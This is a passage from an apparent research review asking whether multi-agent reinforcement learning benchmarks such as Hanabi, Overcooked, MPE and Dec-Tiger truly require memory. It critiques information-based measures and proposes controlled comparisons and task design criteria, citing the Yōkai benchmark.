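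The 26 positive results must therefore come from imperfect estimation. Tessera and colleagues consider the measure validated because it gives positive results in nine in eleven Overcooked V2 layouts, which hide information by design, but only one in five V1 layouts. The estimates may respond to hidden information, but the formula does not explain why they would. A more direct test would be to let teammates share their observations and check whether their returns rise.

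Same-step coupling should also be zero for feed-forward agents, because each one chooses its action independently, given what it sees. In Overcooked V1, where all five layouts passed this test, the normalised values were 0.01 to 0.02 for both feed-forward and recurrent agents. Values this small are weak evidence that the agents were coordinating their actions.

Directed action information doesn't have this problem, because it leaves out the partner's current observation, through which the influence may arrive. Of the three MPE tasks, the speaker-listener task had the highest value, at more than 0.15, as expected, since the listener can learn the target only from the speaker's messages.

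The estimates can also vary greatly between studies. In the 2025 paper, the information that observations carried about actions in Hanabi was 69% of the largest possible value. In the 2026 paper, it was 10% to 14% of the actions' actual entropy. Since the actual entropy can't exceed the largest possible value, the 2026 method should give a higher percentage for the same agents.

Changing an agent's inputs provides evidence that does not rely on these estimates. Tessera and colleagues added noise to the observations of feed-forward agents in two MPE tasks. As they expected, returns fell more in the task where observations had carried more information about actions. Researchers could similarly test memory by erasing a recurrent agent's hidden state partway through an episode, though a drop in reward might only mean that the agent had lost count of the steps.

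### Does Hanabi need memory?

Hanabi is the most surprising case, because its players can't see their own cards. Recurrent agents had a slightly higher median score, by 0.279 points, but the difference was not significant.

This may be partly because the observations already contain a record of the past. In the 2025 experiments, agents could see the entire discard pile, so they did not have to remember which cards had been discarded. Tessera and colleagues acknowledge that other ways of presenting the game might make memory necessary. Even with the full pile in view, an agent might learn something from the order of its partner's hints.

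Tessera and colleagues note that the training methods may also have failed to make good use of memory. Much stronger Hanabi agents do use recurrent networks. Forkel and colleagues trained agents with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), an older relative of the GRU, and an entropy bonus of 0.05, compared with 0.01 in the 2026 study. These agents averaged 24.48 out of 25 with their own partners. The recurrent agent in *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025) receives the game as text and scores about as well with partners from other training runs as with its own.

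These scores don't show that memory was responsible. *Evaluating the Rainbow DQN Agent in Hanabi with Unseen Partners* (2020) lists earlier agents with average scores from 20.64 to 24.6, but they differed in algorithm and training length. The lowest-scoring agent trained for 100 million steps, another trained for 10 billion and scored 22.73, and the highest-scoring agent also searched ahead during play. A fair test would remove the memory from one of the best recurrent agents and retune the rest of its training as carefully as the original's.

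The 2026 study also tested agents only with the partners they had trained with. Memory might matter more with new partners, because an agent would have to work out during the game how they use hints.

### Floors and ceilings

Research on single agents offers a way to test a task without relying on a recurrent network to learn it. In *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025) call a task memory-improvable if agents do better when they receive more information about the state, with everything else roughly equal. An agent that learns to use its memory should perform better than the agent with less information but worse than the agent with more.

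The game Battleship, where a player fires at squares on a grid to sink hidden ships, illustrates this. One agent sees only whether its last shot hit. Another sees a grid of all its earlier hits and misses, which is everything a perfect memory could provide. A third sees the ships themselves. Memory could bring the first agent up to the second's level, but usually not the third's, because remembering past shots does not reveal ships the agent has not yet found.

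Tao and colleagues also show why simply comparing recurrent and feed-forward agents can mislead. In several robot-control tasks, recurrent agents that saw only part of the state did better than memoryless agents that saw all of it. The memoryless agents already had all the information, so the recurrent network must have helped in some way other than filling in what was hidden. Changing the width of the network or the number of parallel environments also had large effects. Tao and colleagues therefore recommend fixing these settings for each task and using them for every method.

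They used this approach to select tasks including Battleship, several mazes and a version of the corridor with a sign at the start. On these tasks, two recurrent methods and a transformer all beat the memoryless agents but did worse than the agents with more information.

For a team, the choice of ceiling matters even more. Two agents in Dec-Tiger would earn 60 over three steps if they could see the tiger, but the best they can do with perfect memory alone is 5.19. Most of the gap between a memoryless team and one that sees the tiger therefore comes from information that neither agent ever had. A better ceiling is the best score the team can reach when each agent has a complete record of its own past and no other information.

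Researchers could combine these ideas in a series of comparisons, each changing one thing.

| Change | What a higher return would suggest |
|---|---|
| Give an open-loop team its observations | The team needs to observe |
| Give a feed-forward team the time step | Counting steps helps |
| Then add a record of each agent's own past | Remembering more than the time step helps |
| Replace the record with a recurrent network, and the return stays high | The network has learned to remember what it needs |
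| Let agents with full records share them | Private information limits the team |

### What a task must contain

A task needs memory if the best joint policy that uses history gets noticeably more reward than any joint policy that uses only current observations and the time step. This can happen only if an agent sometimes gets the same observation at the same step after different histories, and the best action depends on the history.

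Several features of a task can remove this need. The observation may include a summary of the past, like the joint speeds in MaBrax or the discard pile in Hanabi. The surroundings may preserve the information, as when a box-pushing robot can tell what to do next from what is in front of it. If the task always starts the same way and little is random, knowing the time step may be enough. A team may also be able to choose a convention that makes the missing information irrelevant, as in the Prediction Game.

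To make agents remember something, a designer has to vary it between episodes, make it affect the reward, and stop showing it before the agents need it. The agents must also have no easy way to look it up again or leave themselves a reminder. To test whether agents remember their partners' behaviour in particular, the designer needs partners whose earlier experience affects their next actions in a way that the current state does not reveal. The four-step version of Dec-Tiger has this property.

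The card game Yōkai meets many of these requirements. Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2026), in *The Yōkai Learning Environment*, turned it into a benchmark in which players group face-down cards by colour. On each turn, a player privately looks at two cards, moves one card, and then reveals or places a hint. The colours change from game to game, the cards move around, and players have to remember what they saw. They can also infer colours from their partners' moves. If a partner looks at two cards and then puts them together, the cards are probably the same colour. Players score more by ending the game early, but only if they have grouped the cards correctly.

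In most of their experiments, Ruhdorfer and colleagues kept showing agents the colours of cards they had already looked at, which gave the agents a perfect memory of those colours without revealing new ones. Two-player teams trained by other-play averaged 6.6 points with their own partners when they had this aid, but the same recurrent design averaged 0.0 without it. Replacing the GRU with a transformer that had a longer memory raised the score only to 0.3, whereas five people, also without the aid, averaged 5.7 over 25 games.

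The difference between 6.6 and 0.0 shows how much these agents depend on the remembered colours. If feed-forward agents also scored about zero without the aid, comparing them with recurrent agents would show no gap and wrongly suggest that the game does not need memory.
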